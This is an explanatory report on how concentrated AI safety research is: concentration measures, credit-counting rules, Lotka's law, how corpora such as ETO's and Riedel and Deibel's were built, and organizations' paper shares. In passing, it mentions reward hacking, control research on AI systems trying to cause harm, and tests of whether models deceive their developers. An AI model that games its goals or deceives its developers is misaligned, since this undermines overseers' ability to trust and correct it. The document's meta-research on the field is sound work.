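# How concentrated AI safety research is: authors, organizations, funders and citations

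## How concentration in a research field is measured

AI safety research studies how artificial intelligence systems could cause serious harm and how to build, test and oversee them to prevent it. A 2025 conference convened by Singapore produced *The Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2025), which divides the technical work into three areas: assessing risks, developing systems that are trustworthy by design, and controlling systems once they are in use. A follow-up meeting in May 2026 led to *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026), which takes account of the spread of autonomous AI agents and the growth of misuse.

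AI safety researchers work at university groups, such as the Center for Human-Compatible AI at Berkeley, nonprofits, such as METR and Redwood Research, and government institutes, such as the UK AI Security Institute. They also work on safety teams at the frontier labs, the companies that develop the most capable AI models (chiefly Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI). *AI safety field growth analysis 2025*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, estimates that the field had about 1,100 full-time-equivalent staff in 2025, about 600 of them in technical research. Philanthropic donors fund part of the work. The largest is Coefficient Giving, called Open Philanthropy until November 2025, whose money comes mainly from Dustin Moskovitz and Cari Tuna. The *AI safety funder bulletin*, a running list of the field's donors, also includes Longview Philanthropy, Schmidt Sciences and the Survival and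 Flourishing Fund.

AI safety research has no clear boundary, so any claim about its concentration depends on how the field is defined, as well as on what is counted and how the counts are combined. A commenter on the staff count objected that it covers only people at organizations that call themselves AI safety organizations, and so misses academics who do the same work without the label. *Still a drop in the bucket*, from ETO, a research-data project at Georgetown University, uses a very broad definition. Under that definition, the biggest producers of papers are Google, Carnegie Mellon and Stanford, which few people would call AI safety organizations.

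### What a paper's record can show

Bibliometrics, the statistical study of publications and the links between them, starts with the bibliographic record of each paper in a corpus (the set of papers a study counts). The author list shows who writes and with whom. Researchers use the authors' affiliations to count papers by organization and calculate a lab's share of the literature. The acknowledgments usually identify the funders. The references, collected across the whole corpus, show whose work other authors cite.

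None of these measures can substitute for another. A lab could publish few papers and still receive a large share of the citations. A funder could appear in a quarter of all acknowledgments after giving a few small grants to prolific groups. Acknowledgments rarely state the amount given, so they can be used to estimate a funder's share of papers, but calculating its share of money requires grant records.

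Databases also record some parts of a publication more completely than others. *Coverage and metadata completeness and accuracy of African research publications in OpenAlex* (2024) compared OpenAlex, which is free, with Scopus and Web of Science, which require subscriptions. All three had author names for at least 96% of publications. References were present for 89% of publications in Scopus and 95% in Web of Science. Funding data were sparse in all three databases and covered only 6% of publications in OpenAlex. The exact figures for AI safety will differ from these figures for African research, but counting funders in AI safety probably also requires checking the text of the papers.

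Ties between authors can be defined by joint papers or by citations. *Mind the Gap! Pathways Towards Unifying AI Safety and Ethics Research* (2025) used joint papers, arguing that writing together is direct evidence of engagement with someone's research agenda, while a citation is a noisy, one-way sign of influence. The analysis still had to filter its data, because otherwise its measures of connection would have partly reflected how many people had written only one paper.

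### Four measures and a small example

Concentration is how much of a total a few holders account for. For a field with n organizations, let xᵢ be the number of papers from organization i and sᵢ its share of all papers.

The *top share* is the fraction that the largest k holders have between them. With the organizations in order from largest to smallest:

top-k share = s₁ + s₂ + … + sₖ

The *Gini coefficient* takes in the whole distribution. Halffman and Leydesdorff (2010), in *Is Inequality Among Universities Increasing?*, explain it with a curve: line the universities up from smallest to largest and plot their cumulative output. If all are equal the curve is a straight line, and the more unequal they are the further it sags. The Gini measures the area between the line and the curve, relative to the whole area under the line. With the organizations now in order from smallest to largest:

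G = Σ (2i − n − 1) xᵢ ÷ (n Σ xᵢ)

The Gini coefficient is 0 when every organization has an equal share and (n − 1)/n when one of n organizations has everything. For comparison, Halffman and Leydesdorff quote income Ginis of around 0.25 for the Netherlands, Germany and Norway, 0.37 for the United States and 0.47 for Mexico.

The *Herfindahl–Hirschman index*, or HHI, is the sum of the squared shares:

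HHI = s₁² + s₂² + … + sₙ²

Economists use it mainly in competition law. It has a handy interpretation, which *Measuring Diversity in Heterogeneous Information Networks* (2020) gives with books on a shelf: draw two at random, and the HHI is the probability that they are of the same type. (Strictly, the first book has to go back on the shelf before the second draw.)

The *effective number* is 1 ÷ HHI. *The emerging sectoral diversity of startup ecosystems* (2019) explains it as the number of members a system with the same concentration would have if all its members were equal in size.

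In a field where four organizations have 10, 10, 30 and 50 papers, the top two have 80% of the total. For the Gini, n is 4, so the weights 2i − n − 1 are −3, −1, 1 and 3, and the sum is −30 − 10 + 30 + 150 = 140. Dividing by 4 × 100 gives 0.35. The HHI is 0.01 + 0.01 + 0.09 + 0.25 = 0.36. The effective number is 1 ÷ 0.36, or about 2.8, so the papers are about as concentrated as they would be in a field of slightly fewer than three equal-sized organizations.

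Suppose we then add six organizations that belong to the field but have published nothing. The Gini rises from 0.35 to 0.74, even though the original organizations have the same papers as before. The HHI and the effective number don't change, because the new organizations' shares are zero and add nothing to the sum of squared shares.

| | 50, 30, 10, 10 | The same, plus six with no papers | 50, 30, and twenty with one paper each |
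|---|---|---|---|
| Top-two share | 80% | 80% | 80% |
| Gini coefficient | 0.35 | 0.74 | 0.72 |
| HHI | 0.36 | 0.36 | 0.34 |
| Effective number | 2.8 | 2.8 | 2.9 |

The last column replaces the two small organizations with twenty tiny ones. All twenty publish, so they belong in the count, but the Gini coefficient still doubles while the effective number of organizations barely changes.

### Who counts as a member

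The Gini jumps because adding m members with nothing to a field of n multiplies 1 − G by n/(n + m). In the example, 1 − G falls from 0.65 to 0.65 × 4/10 = 0.26, which gives the Gini of 0.74 in the table. Halffman and Leydesdorff recommend rescaling the Gini by n/(n − 1) when comparing small populations of different sizes, so that every population has the same maximum of 1. Rescaling doesn't help much here, because the values are still 0.47 and 0.82.

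A top share avoids this problem only if it refers to a fixed number of holders. The top two organizations have 80% whether there are four organizations or ten, but the share held by the top half rises from 80% to 100%. Statements about "the top 10% of authors" have the same problem as the top half.

Citation research has the same problem with articles that nobody cites. Kozlowski, Andersen and Larivière (2023), in *Uncited articles and their effect on the concentration of citations*, measured concentration from 1980 to 2020 using two methods. The first counts the citations that each year's articles later receive, and gives a Gini between 0.60 and 0.70 with uncited articles included and between 0.45 and 0.60 without them. The second counts the citations that each year's reference lists give to earlier articles. With this method, concentration fell over the four decades if uncited articles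 were included, but rose by 4% to 7% if they were excluded. The trends differ because uncited articles became rarer. Within ten years of publication, 34% of articles from 1980 had no citations, compared with 11% of those from 2010. As more articles received their first citation or two, they joined the bottom of the cited group and made citations within it more unequal.

The HHI has a different weakness, because it mostly reflects the largest holder. In the example, 0.25 of the 0.36 comes from the one organization with 50 papers. *Entropy and Diversity* (2020), a mathematical treatment, places the effective number in a family called the Hill numbers, which differ in how much weight they give to the big holders. It also notes that economists have used the reciprocals of Hill numbers to measure concentration. The family runs from a plain count of the members present, here 4, to one divided by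 the largest share, here 2. The usual effective number of 2.8 is between them. All of these ignore members with nothing, which is sometimes a mistake, because it would be useful to know if half the institutions that set out to do safety research never published any.

The HHI also depends heavily on what counts as one organization. Merging the two largest organizations in the example raises it from 0.36 to 0.66 and lowers the effective number to 1.5. This affects counts of AI labs, because Google Brain and DeepMind were separate research groups until they merged in 2023. Halffman and Leydesdorff had the same difficulty with universities that merge, split or change names, and concluded that such data need to be checked by hand. They suggest comparing only a fixed range of institutions, such as the 500 most productive, to deal with the long tail of barely active ones. They also advise reporting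 top shares alongside the Gini, since a single overall figure doesn't show where in the distribution a change happened.

The length of the period also affects measured concentration. *The Gold Rush in AI4Math* (2026), a study of AI-assisted mathematics papers, calculated Gini coefficients for each month from March to August 2026 and for the whole sample. Concentration was lower in every month except May than in the whole sample. Institutions that appear month after month build up larger totals than those that appear once, so the same field looks more concentrated over a longer period.

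### Splitting the credit for a joint paper

So far each paper has counted toward one organization. Most AI papers have several authors, often from several organizations, so anyone measuring concentration has to decide how to divide credit for each paper.

*Full counting* credits each organization on a paper with the whole paper, while *fractional counting* divides the credit among the authors. If a paper has ten authors, two at a frontier lab and eight at one university, the lab gets 1 under full counting and 0.2 under fractional counting, a fivefold difference. The fractional version of the Leiden Ranking of universities works the same way, so a university with two of a paper's five authors receives 0.4.

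There are more than two options. Gauffriau (2020), in *Counting methods introduced into the bibliometric research literature 1970-2018*, found 32 of them and argues that the split into full and fractional is too coarse. Five common rules give the following results for the ten-author paper:

| Rule | Lab | University |
|---|---|---|
| One credit for every author | 2 | 8 |
| One credit for every organization (full counting) | 1 | 1 |
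| One credit, split equally between organizations | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| One credit, split equally between authors (fractional counting) | 0.2 | 0.8 |
| Everything to the first author's organization | 0 or 1 | 1 or 0 |

*A review of the literature on citation impact indicators* (2015) notes that when papers are assigned to countries by full counting, the country totals add up to more than the number of papers in the world. The same problem affects organizations. In a field consisting only of the paper above, the lab and the university would each be on 100% of papers, and using those percentages as shares would give an HHI of 2, although the index has a maximum of 1. The HHI requires each organization's share of the field, and a lab that appears on 30% of papers does not necessarily have a 30% share.

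Which method is fairer depends on what the lab's two authors did. A credit of 0.2 is too little if one had the idea and the other supervised the project, and a full credit is far too much if they supplied access to a model and read a draft. *Field-normalized citation impact indicators and the choice of an appropriate counting method* (2015) reviews the usual arguments and favors fractional counting for many purposes. Both methods give every co-author equal weight whatever they contributed, although critics raise this as an objection to fractional counting. Full counting is more intuitive, since researchers tend to feel that a joint paper is as much theirs as a solo one, but it gives an advantage to those who collaborate most.

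Full and fractional counting both seem useful for studying AI safety research. Full counting shows how often an organization takes part in the field's papers, and fractional counting shows roughly how much of the authorship it supplies. A lab whose staff mostly join other people's projects will look far larger under full counting. *Real-World Gaps in AI Governance Research* (2025) uses fractional counting to compare companies' AI safety papers with those of universities. Many studies never explain their choice. Gauffriau cites an earlier check of 99 bibliometric studies, which found that the counting method could have affected the results of two thirds of them.

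### Why skewed output is normal

In most sciences, about a tenth of the authors write half the papers, so finding the same in AI safety would not show that the field is unusually concentrated.

Alfred Lotka noticed the pattern in 1926. If f(n) is the fraction of authors with n papers, then

f(n) = C ÷ nᵃ

where C is a constant and the exponent a is close to 2 (later work found that it varies by discipline). For every 100 authors with one paper there are about 25 with two, 11 with three, and a single author with ten. Cut the list off there and round to whole people, and the result is 155 authors who have written 294 papers, if none of the papers is shared. The most productive tenth of them wrote about a third. The Gini is 0.37.

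These figures grow with the field. If the list runs to authors with 100 papers instead of ten and the exponent stays at 2, the top tenth's share rises from a third to about 55%, only because some people have had the time and room to write many more papers. A fair comparison for AI safety is therefore another field of the same age and size, measured with the same counting rule, rather than an old discipline like physics.

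Recent data fit the general pattern, if not always the exact formula. *Scientometric Analysis of the German IR Community within TREC & CLEF* (2025) looked at German researchers in information retrieval, the branch of computing behind search engines, and estimated an exponent quite close to Lotka's. In *The Gold Rush in AI4Math*, 83.6% of 2,764 authors appear on one paper and 11.4% on two. That is a ratio of about seven to one, where Lotka's exponent of 2 would give four to one, presumably because a few months leave little time for another paper. (A field full of one-paper authors is not necessarily a concentrated one. If nobody writes more than two papers, nobody can have much of the total.)

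Frota, Sampaio Filho and colleagues (2026), in *Causal asymmetry suggests productivity underlies scientific collaboration*, examined 26,876 Brazilian researchers who had held a competitive national fellowship. They found that a lognormal distribution described the researchers' publication counts much better than a power law like Lotka's. In a lognormal distribution, the logarithms of the counts follow a bell curve. The counts are still very uneven, but extremely high ones are rarer than under a power law. Kwiek and Roszka (2026), in *Top performers and top journals*, report from their earlier work that the top 1% of Polish scientists produced about 10% of the country's publications and the top 10% produced about half, with little change over three decades.

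A high top share or Gini coefficient for AI safety would not by itself show that the field is unusually concentrated. It becomes informative when compared with a matched baseline or with a null model, a randomized version of the same data that shows what the measure would be if the pattern under test were absent.

### Concentration and cumulative advantage

Concentration describes a field at one moment, and very different histories can lead to the same concentration. People who worry about it often have one kind of history in mind, in which a few groups get in early and their early success brings them money, recruits and attention, which bring further success. Sociologists call this process cumulative advantage. In 1968 Robert Merton described its best-known version, the Matthew effect, in which eminent scientists get more credit than unknown ones for comparable work.

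The same Gini can result from different histories. The four organizations from earlier, with 50, 30, 10 and 10 papers, have a Gini of 0.35 however they reached those totals. They might have published five, three, one and one papers a year for ten years because they had different numbers of staff from the start, with early output having no effect on later output. Or they might have been level after two years, until one had a lucky hit that attracted a large donor. For individuals, the rival explanation to cumulative advantage is the "sacred spark", the idea that some scientists are exceptionally good from the beginning. Kwiek and Roszka point out that cumulative advantage has trouble explaining differences among the youngest scientists, who have not had time to accumulate anything.

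Telling these apart requires data from at least two dates. *Heavy-Tailed Distribution of the Number of Papers within Scientific Journals* (2020) defines cumulative advantage as the case where the ratio of the leading author's output to another author's is at least as large at the later date as at the earlier one. A growing ratio is good evidence of cumulative advantage, but a constant one is ambiguous, because the organizations with the steady pace of five, three, one and one would also keep the same ratios.

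In 1974 Paul Allison and John Stewart proposed a partial way to test for cumulative advantage with data from a single year. If advantage accumulates, the gaps between people who started at the same time should widen, so inequality should be greater among researchers late in their careers than among beginners. Frota and colleagues applied the test to their Brazilian fellows, grouping them by years since the PhD. The Gini for publications rose steadily with career age, by 0.019 per decade. The Gini for numbers of co-authors was higher throughout, about 0.6 against 0.4, but it fell between 10 and 20 years, rose until 30, then stayed flat. Co-author numbers were more unequal than publications yet showed a weaker sign of cumulative advantage, which is a good reason not to infer cumulative advantage from a high Gini alone.

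The test is only partial because the groups contain different people. Researchers thirty years past the PhD trained under different conditions, and those in this sample also won a fellowship and kept publishing for at least ten years. It is better to follow the same people over time, as *Individual and gender inequality in computer science* (2023) did for cohorts of computer scientists who started between 1970 and 2000. It estimated an exponent for how strongly past success feeds into later success. Any value above zero indicates cumulative advantage. For the 1970 cohort, the exponent was about 0.8 for citations but began at only about 0.3 for publications, so cumulative advantage can be strong in one measure and weak in another within the same careers. Perc (2014), in *The Matthew effect in empirical data*, reviews such methods along with findings on collaboration, citations and career length,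 and discusses whether chance or some form of optimization causes the effect.

The two can move in opposite directions, particularly in a fast-growing field. Suppose the organization with 50 papers doubles its total to 100 while its three rivals publish nothing more, and a hundred newcomers publish one paper each. The leader's advantage over its original rivals has grown, but its share of the field has fallen from 50% to 40%.

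## Which papers count as AI safety

Researchers have described AI safety using corpora of 200, 2,300 and 45,000 papers. A lab with 50 papers in each would account for 25% of the first, about 2% of the second and about 0.1% of the third. The real differences would be a little smaller, because a larger corpus usually includes more of the lab's papers. The people who built these corpora also disagree about what counts as safety research, and their rules for including papers can change which organizations rank highest.

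### How the main corpora were built

The largest corpus comes from ETO, which defines safety research as work on making AI systems do their intended job in real-world conditions with minimal adverse side effects. This includes work on robustness, explainability, unwanted bias, alignment with human values, and testing systems in use. It usually excludes research agendas, most work on privacy, and arguments about what fairness should mean, and papers on public policy are unlikely to qualify. The rule against research agendas would probably exclude *Concrete Problems in AI Safety*, a 2016 paper listing open problems that has about 5,000 citations.

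ETO's *Documentation* of its database explains how the staff turned this definition into a classifier. They read the titles and abstracts of 2,806 articles and labeled each one as safety or not. Colleagues independently labeled 256 of the same articles, and the two sets of labels agreed 75% of the time. ETO then wrote 83 rough rules, mostly keyword matches, used them to label a larger set of articles automatically, and trained a model on the result. In tests against hand labels, 73.1% of the articles the model marked as safety were safety articles (its precision), and it found 79.8% of all the safety articles (its recall).

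If those rates held throughout, about 12,000 of the 45,000 articles would not be about safety, and the model would have missed about 8,000 that were. The true precision is probably lower, because ETO picked many of its hand-labeled articles from places likely to contain safety work, and safety work makes up only about 2% of AI research overall. False positives also lower the measured shares of safety specialists. If a lab wrote 10% of the real safety papers and 1% of the false positives, a precision of 73.1% would lower its measured share to about 7.6%.

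Other researchers can check the labels because ETO publishes them for works in OpenAlex and describes the dataset in its *Documentation*. The figure of 45,000 covers 2018–2023, but ETO's dashboard now covers 2019–2024, according to its *Announcing Updates to the Research Almanac*.

A tracker released in 2026 covers far fewer papers. Its builders had a language model read the titles and abstracts of all 55,794 papers that the three main machine learning conferences (ICLR, ICML and NeurIPS) had accepted since 2019. The model sorted the papers into four classes: AI safety, truthfulness and reliability, ethics and fairness, and general capabilities. The safety class contains 2,328 papers, or 4.2% of the total, and 75% of those date from 2025 and 2026.

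In 2020, Jess Riedel and Angelica Deibel built a database to help donors compare organizations that work on the safety of transformative AI, meaning AI powerful enough to change society as much as the industrial revolution did. They named 17 organizations that focus at least partly on the subject, including DeepMind, OpenAI, the Center for Human-Compatible AI (CHAI) and the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI). They tried to collect everything these organizations had produced for formal publication from 2016 to 2020, which came to about 360 items. The database also has about 570 other items, including blog posts, older papers and work from elsewhere, but Riedel and Deibel did not try to cover such material fully and largely left it out of their analysis.

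The smallest corpus has 200 papers from 2015 to 2025. Social science PhD students at Columbia University chose them by hand to represent what people in the field regard as its canon. The students said they had considered a quantitative rule but worried that keywords would distort a fragmented field. They started from landmark papers, followed discussions on X and web forums, and searched Google Scholar for the work of prominent researchers. They also compared their list with four reading lists, including the references in a safety textbook by Dan Hendrycks. This is a reasonable way to find a canon, but a poor basis for deciding whether a few people dominate the field, because searching for prominent researchers by name favors their papers.

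Keyword searches favor people who often use the phrase being searched for, and plenty of research on interpretability or on training models to follow instructions never mentions "AI safety". *Global Trends and Governance Insights in AI Safety* (Azmi, Abdul Rahim and Hassan, 2025) searched Scopus for documents with "AI safety" or "safe AI" in the title, abstract or keywords, and found 608 from 1995 to June 2025. The University of Louisville and Oxford tie for first place with 25 documents each, and neither OpenAI nor Anthropic is in the top 20. Roman Yampolskiy, who works at Louisville and is the most prolific author in the corpus, also has 25 documents.

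Searching for more phrases introduces a different kind of error by bringing in papers from other fields. For *AI safety*, Juric, Sandic and Brcic (2020) wrote separate Scopus queries for explainability, fairness, value alignment and other topics, and adjusted them until about 90% of the results they sampled were relevant. This checked the queries' precision but did not measure how many papers they missed. The journal with the most technical papers in the results is *Expert Systems with Applications*, and "decision trees" and "fuzzy systems" are among the most common keywords, so few people who worry about advanced AI would recognize this as their field.

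One way to identify AI safety papers is to search broadly and then read the results. For *AI Safety for Everyone*, Gyevnar and Kasirzadeh (2025) searched Scopus and Web of Science for AI papers with words beginning "safe", "robust" or "align", and found 2,666. They added 117 by following citations from 11 influential papers. After reading the papers, they kept 383 of the 2,783, about one in seven. They rejected papers that were not mainly about AI, gave no clear safety motive, or applied only to one narrow use.

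*Bridging the Gap in the Responsible AI Divides* (Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh, 2026) later expanded this collection to 1,780 papers by adding work from 35 labs and individual researchers, including preprints from their websites. If the expanded collection includes all 383 original papers, nearly four fifths of it came from those 35 sources.

| Corpus | Size | Years | Rule for inclusion | What is left out |
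|---|---|---|---|---|
| ETO | About 45,000 articles | 2018–2023 | Classifier trained to apply a broad definition | Articles with no English title or abstract, research agendas, most policy papers |
| 2026 conference tracker | 2,328 of 55,794 papers | 2019–2026 | Language model applies a narrow definition to titles and abstracts | Journals, workshops, preprints, reports, posts |
| Riedel and Deibel's database | About 360 items | 2016–2020 | Motivated by the safety of transformative AI, from 17 named organizations | Work from anywhere else, web posts |
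| Columbia students' canon | 200 papers | 2015–2025 | Chosen by hand | Less prominent work |
| Azmi and colleagues | 608 documents | 1995–June 2025 | "AI safety" or "safe AI" in title, abstract or keywords | Papers with other wording, anything not in Scopus |
| Gyevnar and Kasirzadeh, 2025 | 383 papers | To November 2023 | Keyword search, then reading | Most preprints, all forum posts |
| Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh, 2026 | 1,780 papers | To July 2025 | The 383 papers plus work from 35 labs and researchers | Preprints from anyone not on the list |

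### The dispute over motivation

When Riedel and Deibel released their database, a machine learning researcher commented that it leaned heavily toward large organizations such as DeepMind and CHAI. The commenter compared two papers by Hendrycks, then a PhD student, about image classifiers that fail on noisy or blurred pictures. The database included AugMix, a training method that reduces such failures. It omitted his benchmark of common corruptions and perturbations, which came out the same year and had four times as many citations, enough to top the 2019 list by a wide margin. The commenter said the main difference was that AugMix had co-authors at DeepMind, and thought this bias affected junior PhD students most. The database also omitted early papers by Eric Wong and Jeremy Cohen on how to prove that small changes to an input can't change a network's answer.

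Riedel replied that the bias was toward safety organizations rather than large ones, and that small safety organizations were, if anything, better covered because they tended to answer emails. He agreed that the database was unfair to researchers with no such affiliation, but said that asking organizations for lists and taking references from review articles were the only efficient ways he and Deibel had found to find papers. He added the missing papers but predicted that the next review would remove them.

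He expected this because the database's main criterion was that a paper be "directly motivated by" the challenge of making transformative AI go well. Riedel and Deibel excluded any paper that its authors would probably have written without that concern. Riedel thought the Hendrycks papers failed this test, since people would want image classifiers to cope with blurred pictures anyway.

He judged papers by motivation for mostly practical reasons. He wanted to include papers that were explicitly about transformative AI, and also some that never mentioned it, because at some institutions the subject would seem too strange to bring up. He couldn't include everything relevant to safety, because there was far too much of it. He couldn't select by quality either, because neither he nor Deibel had the technical background to assess it. So he chose papers on topics unusually likely to lead to results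 about transformative AI. He called these papers "motivated", whatever the authors' personal reasons for writing them.

The commenter answered that most of the CHAI and DeepMind papers in the database would fail the same test. About half of the DeepMind papers were on almost the same topics as those by Wong and Cohen, and some were follow-ups to Wong's. Judging motivation could also make the bias worse, because a reader who can't see why someone wrote a paper will rely on the name of the organization. If a few people at MIRI had worked on the same kind of proofs and other academics had ignored them, their papers would surely have been included, so the commenter thought it made little sense to leave out work that had started a line of research.

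Riedel conceded much of this. He said he would also drop most of the DeepMind papers that resembled Wong's and Cohen's, and that the hypothetical MIRI papers should not be included either. MIRI, though, would probably have explained a link to transformative AI, which would have made the papers easier for a layman to accept. He liked the idea of including notable early work even if its connection to safety was less direct, but judging what was notable would require experts, and the database was a side project.

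The commenter was right about the effect on the counts. Riedel and Deibel could have treated robustness papers consistently by dropping them all, which would have removed many DeepMind papers and very few by outsiders. They could also have included them all, which would have left DeepMind's total about the same and added many papers by other people. DeepMind's share of the database would probably have fallen either way. Their criterion makes sense for advising donors, who want to know what their money might buy, but using it to measure concentration is risky.

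The inclusion rule is also difficult for other people to apply. *RAFT* (Alex, Lifland and colleagues, 2021), a set of 11 text classification tasks, includes one based on the database. Crowd workers were given the rule and 50 labeled examples, then labeled 100 more papers, with five workers voting on each. They scored 0.61, where 1 means perfect agreement with the database, compared with an average of 0.74 across all 11 tasks. GPT-3 scored 0.66 on this task. Experts in AI safety would surely have done better, but the low scores suggest that deciding which papers count depends a good deal on knowledge of the field, and perhaps of its organizations, that the written rule doesn't contain.

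Gyevnar and Kasirzadeh used citation counts to choose representative works of safety research, including the benchmark that Riedel considered borderline. More papers in their review address noise and outliers than any other risk.

### Corpora built from organizations' own lists

A corpus gathered from organizations' own lists can't show how much work happens elsewhere. Suppose these organizations produced 300 papers and everyone else produced 900, so the organizations' true share is 25%. A compiler who asks the organizations for their papers will find nearly all 300. If the compiler also finds a tenth of the other 900 by reading review articles, the corpus will have about 390 papers, and the organizations' share will appear to be about 77%.

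Riedel and Deibel's data look much like this. Of the 92 technical papers intended for formal publication that they listed for 2019, 73 (79%) came from the named organizations. For 2020, 50 of 82 (61%) did. These percentages could mean that the organizations did most of the work, or that most of it happened elsewhere and Riedel and Deibel rarely came across it. They left unaffiliated papers out of most of their analysis because they expected the patchy coverage to bias it. Readers can still use their counts to compare the named organizations with each other.

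Riedel and Deibel normally credited a paper to an organization based on the paper's author affiliations or funding acknowledgment, but in a few cases they added or removed a credit because the organization told them how much support it had given.

The conference tracker offers a better test because the language model sorted every accepted paper, regardless of author, before anyone looked for organizations. The builders then searched the full text of about 2,300 safety papers for a list of known safety organizations, training programs and funders, and found a connection in only about 600. The proportion fell from 5 of 9 papers in 2019 to 150 of 954 in 2026. These are slight underestimates, since the builders think they missed about 10% of affiliations. They also depend on what was on the list, but leaving an organization off does not remove its papers from the total.

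The same problem affects attempts to improve a corpus. One reader of the Columbia students' post pointed out that MATS, a fellowship program for new safety researchers, had contributed to about 185 papers, and suggested adding everything from the websites of such programs and other safety organizations. That would probably more than double the corpus and fill a real gap, but it would also make the students' results depend on which organizations keep tidy lists of publications. Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh had a good reason to use lab websites, because they wanted to compare the ideas in safety research with those in AI ethics, and much of the latest safety work never goes through peer review. But the labs' share of their 1,780 papers partly reflects this choice of sources, so it may differ from the labs' share of the field.

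### Posts, web pages and unpublished work

Most of these corpora leave out posts on LessWrong and the Alignment Forum, two sites where many safety researchers publish and discuss ideas. These sites are the main outlets for some independent researchers and small nonprofits, so leaving them out raises the measured share of universities and large labs. It could also make authorship look less concentrated if a few people write a large part of the posts. Posts are hard to include because a typical post contains less research than a typical paper and nobody has a complete list of the serious ones. Still, including them can change the results. The number of technical papers in Riedel and Deibel's database fell between 2019 and 2020, but the total including web content rose.

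Frontier labs publish a lot on their own websites, and leaving that work out makes the labs look smaller. *Competing Visions of Ethical AI* (2026), a study of how OpenAI discusses ethics, collected 424 articles from the news and research sections of the company's site, compared with 30 formal publications that dealt with the subject. Many of the articles are announcements rather than research, so the true gap is much smaller than 424 to 30, but a corpus limited to journals and conferences would miss all 424. Scopus searches also miss papers that labs release only as preprints. OpenAlex includes preprints but lacks many of Anthropic's papers.

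Some research never becomes public. MIRI decided not to publish most of its work, which Juric and colleagues attribute to security concerns. They suggest that similar decisions may explain the low counts for topics such as reward hacking, where a system exploits flaws in its goal. ETO's *Documentation* of its dashboard warns that companies and militaries may never write up their research, and that no one can know how much of it exists. Paper counts therefore probably underestimate the frontier labs' share of all the work, since these labs have the largest secret projects and commercial reasons to keep them secret, but this doesn't affect the labs' share of the work other researchers can read.

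ETO includes only articles with an English title or abstract, which inflates the shares of American and British organizations at the expense of Chinese ones. Articles with no recorded affiliation lower every organization's share a little, because ETO counts them in the field's total but can't credit them to any organization.

Restricting a corpus to the main conferences excludes workshop papers, which are often a new researcher's first publication, and so favors established groups. It also underrepresents some topics. Only 9 of the 2,328 papers in the tracker are about control, the study of how to use AI systems safely even if they are trying to cause harm. Redwood Research, which helped start this work, will therefore look less important in this corpus than it is.

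### Narrow and broad definitions

A narrow definition makes sense if the reason for measuring concentration is the worry that a few groups decide how humanity prepares for AI systems that might escape its control. The thousands of other people who study noisy data do little to ease that worry. *Whose Safety?* (2026), which analyzed 69,290 papers, limits AI safety to work that protects highly capable systems against misalignment, misuse and loss of control. It puts explainability in a separate class with truthfulness and reliability, and notes that both safety and ethics researchers claim this work.

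Another argument for a narrow definition concerns incentives. *Safetywashing* (2024) compared dozens of models and found that scores on many safety benchmarks rise with general ability and the computing power used in training. A company could therefore present an ordinary improvement as progress on safety. In a broad corpus, the biggest developers could increase their share with papers about making their products work better. *Safetywashing* proposes limiting safety research to goals that are measurably separate from general capabilities. This has an advantage over Riedel and Deibel's test because it doesn't depend on who wrote a paper or why. But it would be hard to apply to thousands of papers, since many have no benchmark to compare with general capabilities.

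Supporters of a broad definition argue that the narrow one describes a particular research community rather than the whole subject. Gyevnar and Kasirzadeh argue that tying AI safety to existential risk excludes researchers who approach it from other directions, misleads the public about the field, and may turn people who doubt such risks against safety measures in general. They also point out that the technical problems overlap. Work on reinforcement learning, for example, addresses both present failures and whether a future system would accept correction. *What Is AI Safety?* (2025) criticizes researchers and organizations that confine the field to catastrophic risks from future systems, even though some in the field describe its purpose as reducing harm from AI in general. If these critics are right, researchers who use a narrow corpus will find that a small community dominates AI safety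 partly because they have defined the field as that community's work.

The right definition of AI safety depends on the question. Competition lawyers face a similar problem, and they usually define a market to include the products that customers would accept as substitutes. For AI safety, this would mean asking whether someone who needed a particular piece of research could get it from another group. A university team that studies adversarial inputs (ones designed to fool a model) could probably take over a lab's work on attacks against chatbots, but a team that studies mislabeled training images probably couldn't replace a group that tests whether models deceive their developers. By this standard, ETO's corpus is too broad for questions about catastrophic risk, and Riedel and Deibel's is too narrow because it leaves out capable people who work on the same problems without the same connections.

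A broad definition of AI safety usually makes the field look less concentrated, because it includes university researchers from all over machine learning, but small changes to the definition matter too. Interpretability, the study of what happens inside a model, accounts for 28% of the safety papers in the conference tracker. The tracker puts explainable AI, an older and largely academic field with similar aims, under truthfulness and reliability rather than safety. Counting it as safety would probably lower the frontier labs' share, even though most outsiders couldn't tell it apart from interpretability. The tracker's builders also scored each safety paper on how central safety is to it and published their data, so anyone can check how much an organization's share changes at different cutoffs.

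## Organizations' shares of published papers

Under a broad definition of AI safety, no organization appears on much more than 1% of the papers. Under a narrow definition, Google DeepMind appears on about 5%, and the three main frontier labs together appear on at most about 11%.

### The broad count

ETO publishes the number of AI safety articles from each leading organization for 2019–2024, but not the share of the total that each number represents. The total has to come from the figures for countries. American organizations have 11,829 articles, which ETO gives as 21% of the field, so there are about 56,000 articles in all. (Because ETO rounds its percentages, the total could be anywhere from 55,000 to 58,000. China's 6,772 articles, at 12%, point to much the same number.)

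| Organization | Articles, 2019–2024 | Share of about 56,000 |
|---|---|---|
| Carnegie Mellon University | 646 | 1.1% |
| Tsinghua University | 588 | 1.0% |
| Chinese Academy of Sciences | 494 | 0.9% |
| Massachusetts Institute of Technology | 452 | 0.8% |
| Stanford University | 445 | 0.8% |
| University of California, Berkeley | 412 | 0.7% |
| Google (probably) | 363 | 0.6% |
| Georgia Institute of Technology | 358 | 0.6% |
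| Technical University of Munich | 340 | 0.6% |
| Microsoft | 326 | 0.6% |

These ten add up to 4,424 articles, or about 8% of the total. Their real share is lower because ETO uses full counting, so the sum includes some joint articles more than once.

Missing affiliations, by contrast, can make the top organizations' share look smaller than it is. ETO doesn't say how many articles lack an affiliation, but the number could be large, because the ten leading countries have only about 31,800 articles between them, even counting international papers more than once. If half of all the articles had no affiliation, the top ten organizations would have up to 16% of the other half, which is still far from dominating the field. Among the most-cited tenth of articles, the top ten, a slightly different set of organizations, have a larger share of up to 18%.

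The table marks Google as probable because the name is missing from the text of ETO's table, but the evidence for Google is strong. The row belongs to an American company that also ranks first in ETO's separate list of companies, ahead of Microsoft and IBM. ETO named Google as the biggest producer of safety articles in the previous edition, which covered 2018–2023. ETO's *Private-sector AI-Related Activity Tracker* also ranks Alphabet, Google's parent, first for AI articles of all kinds, followed by Microsoft and IBM.

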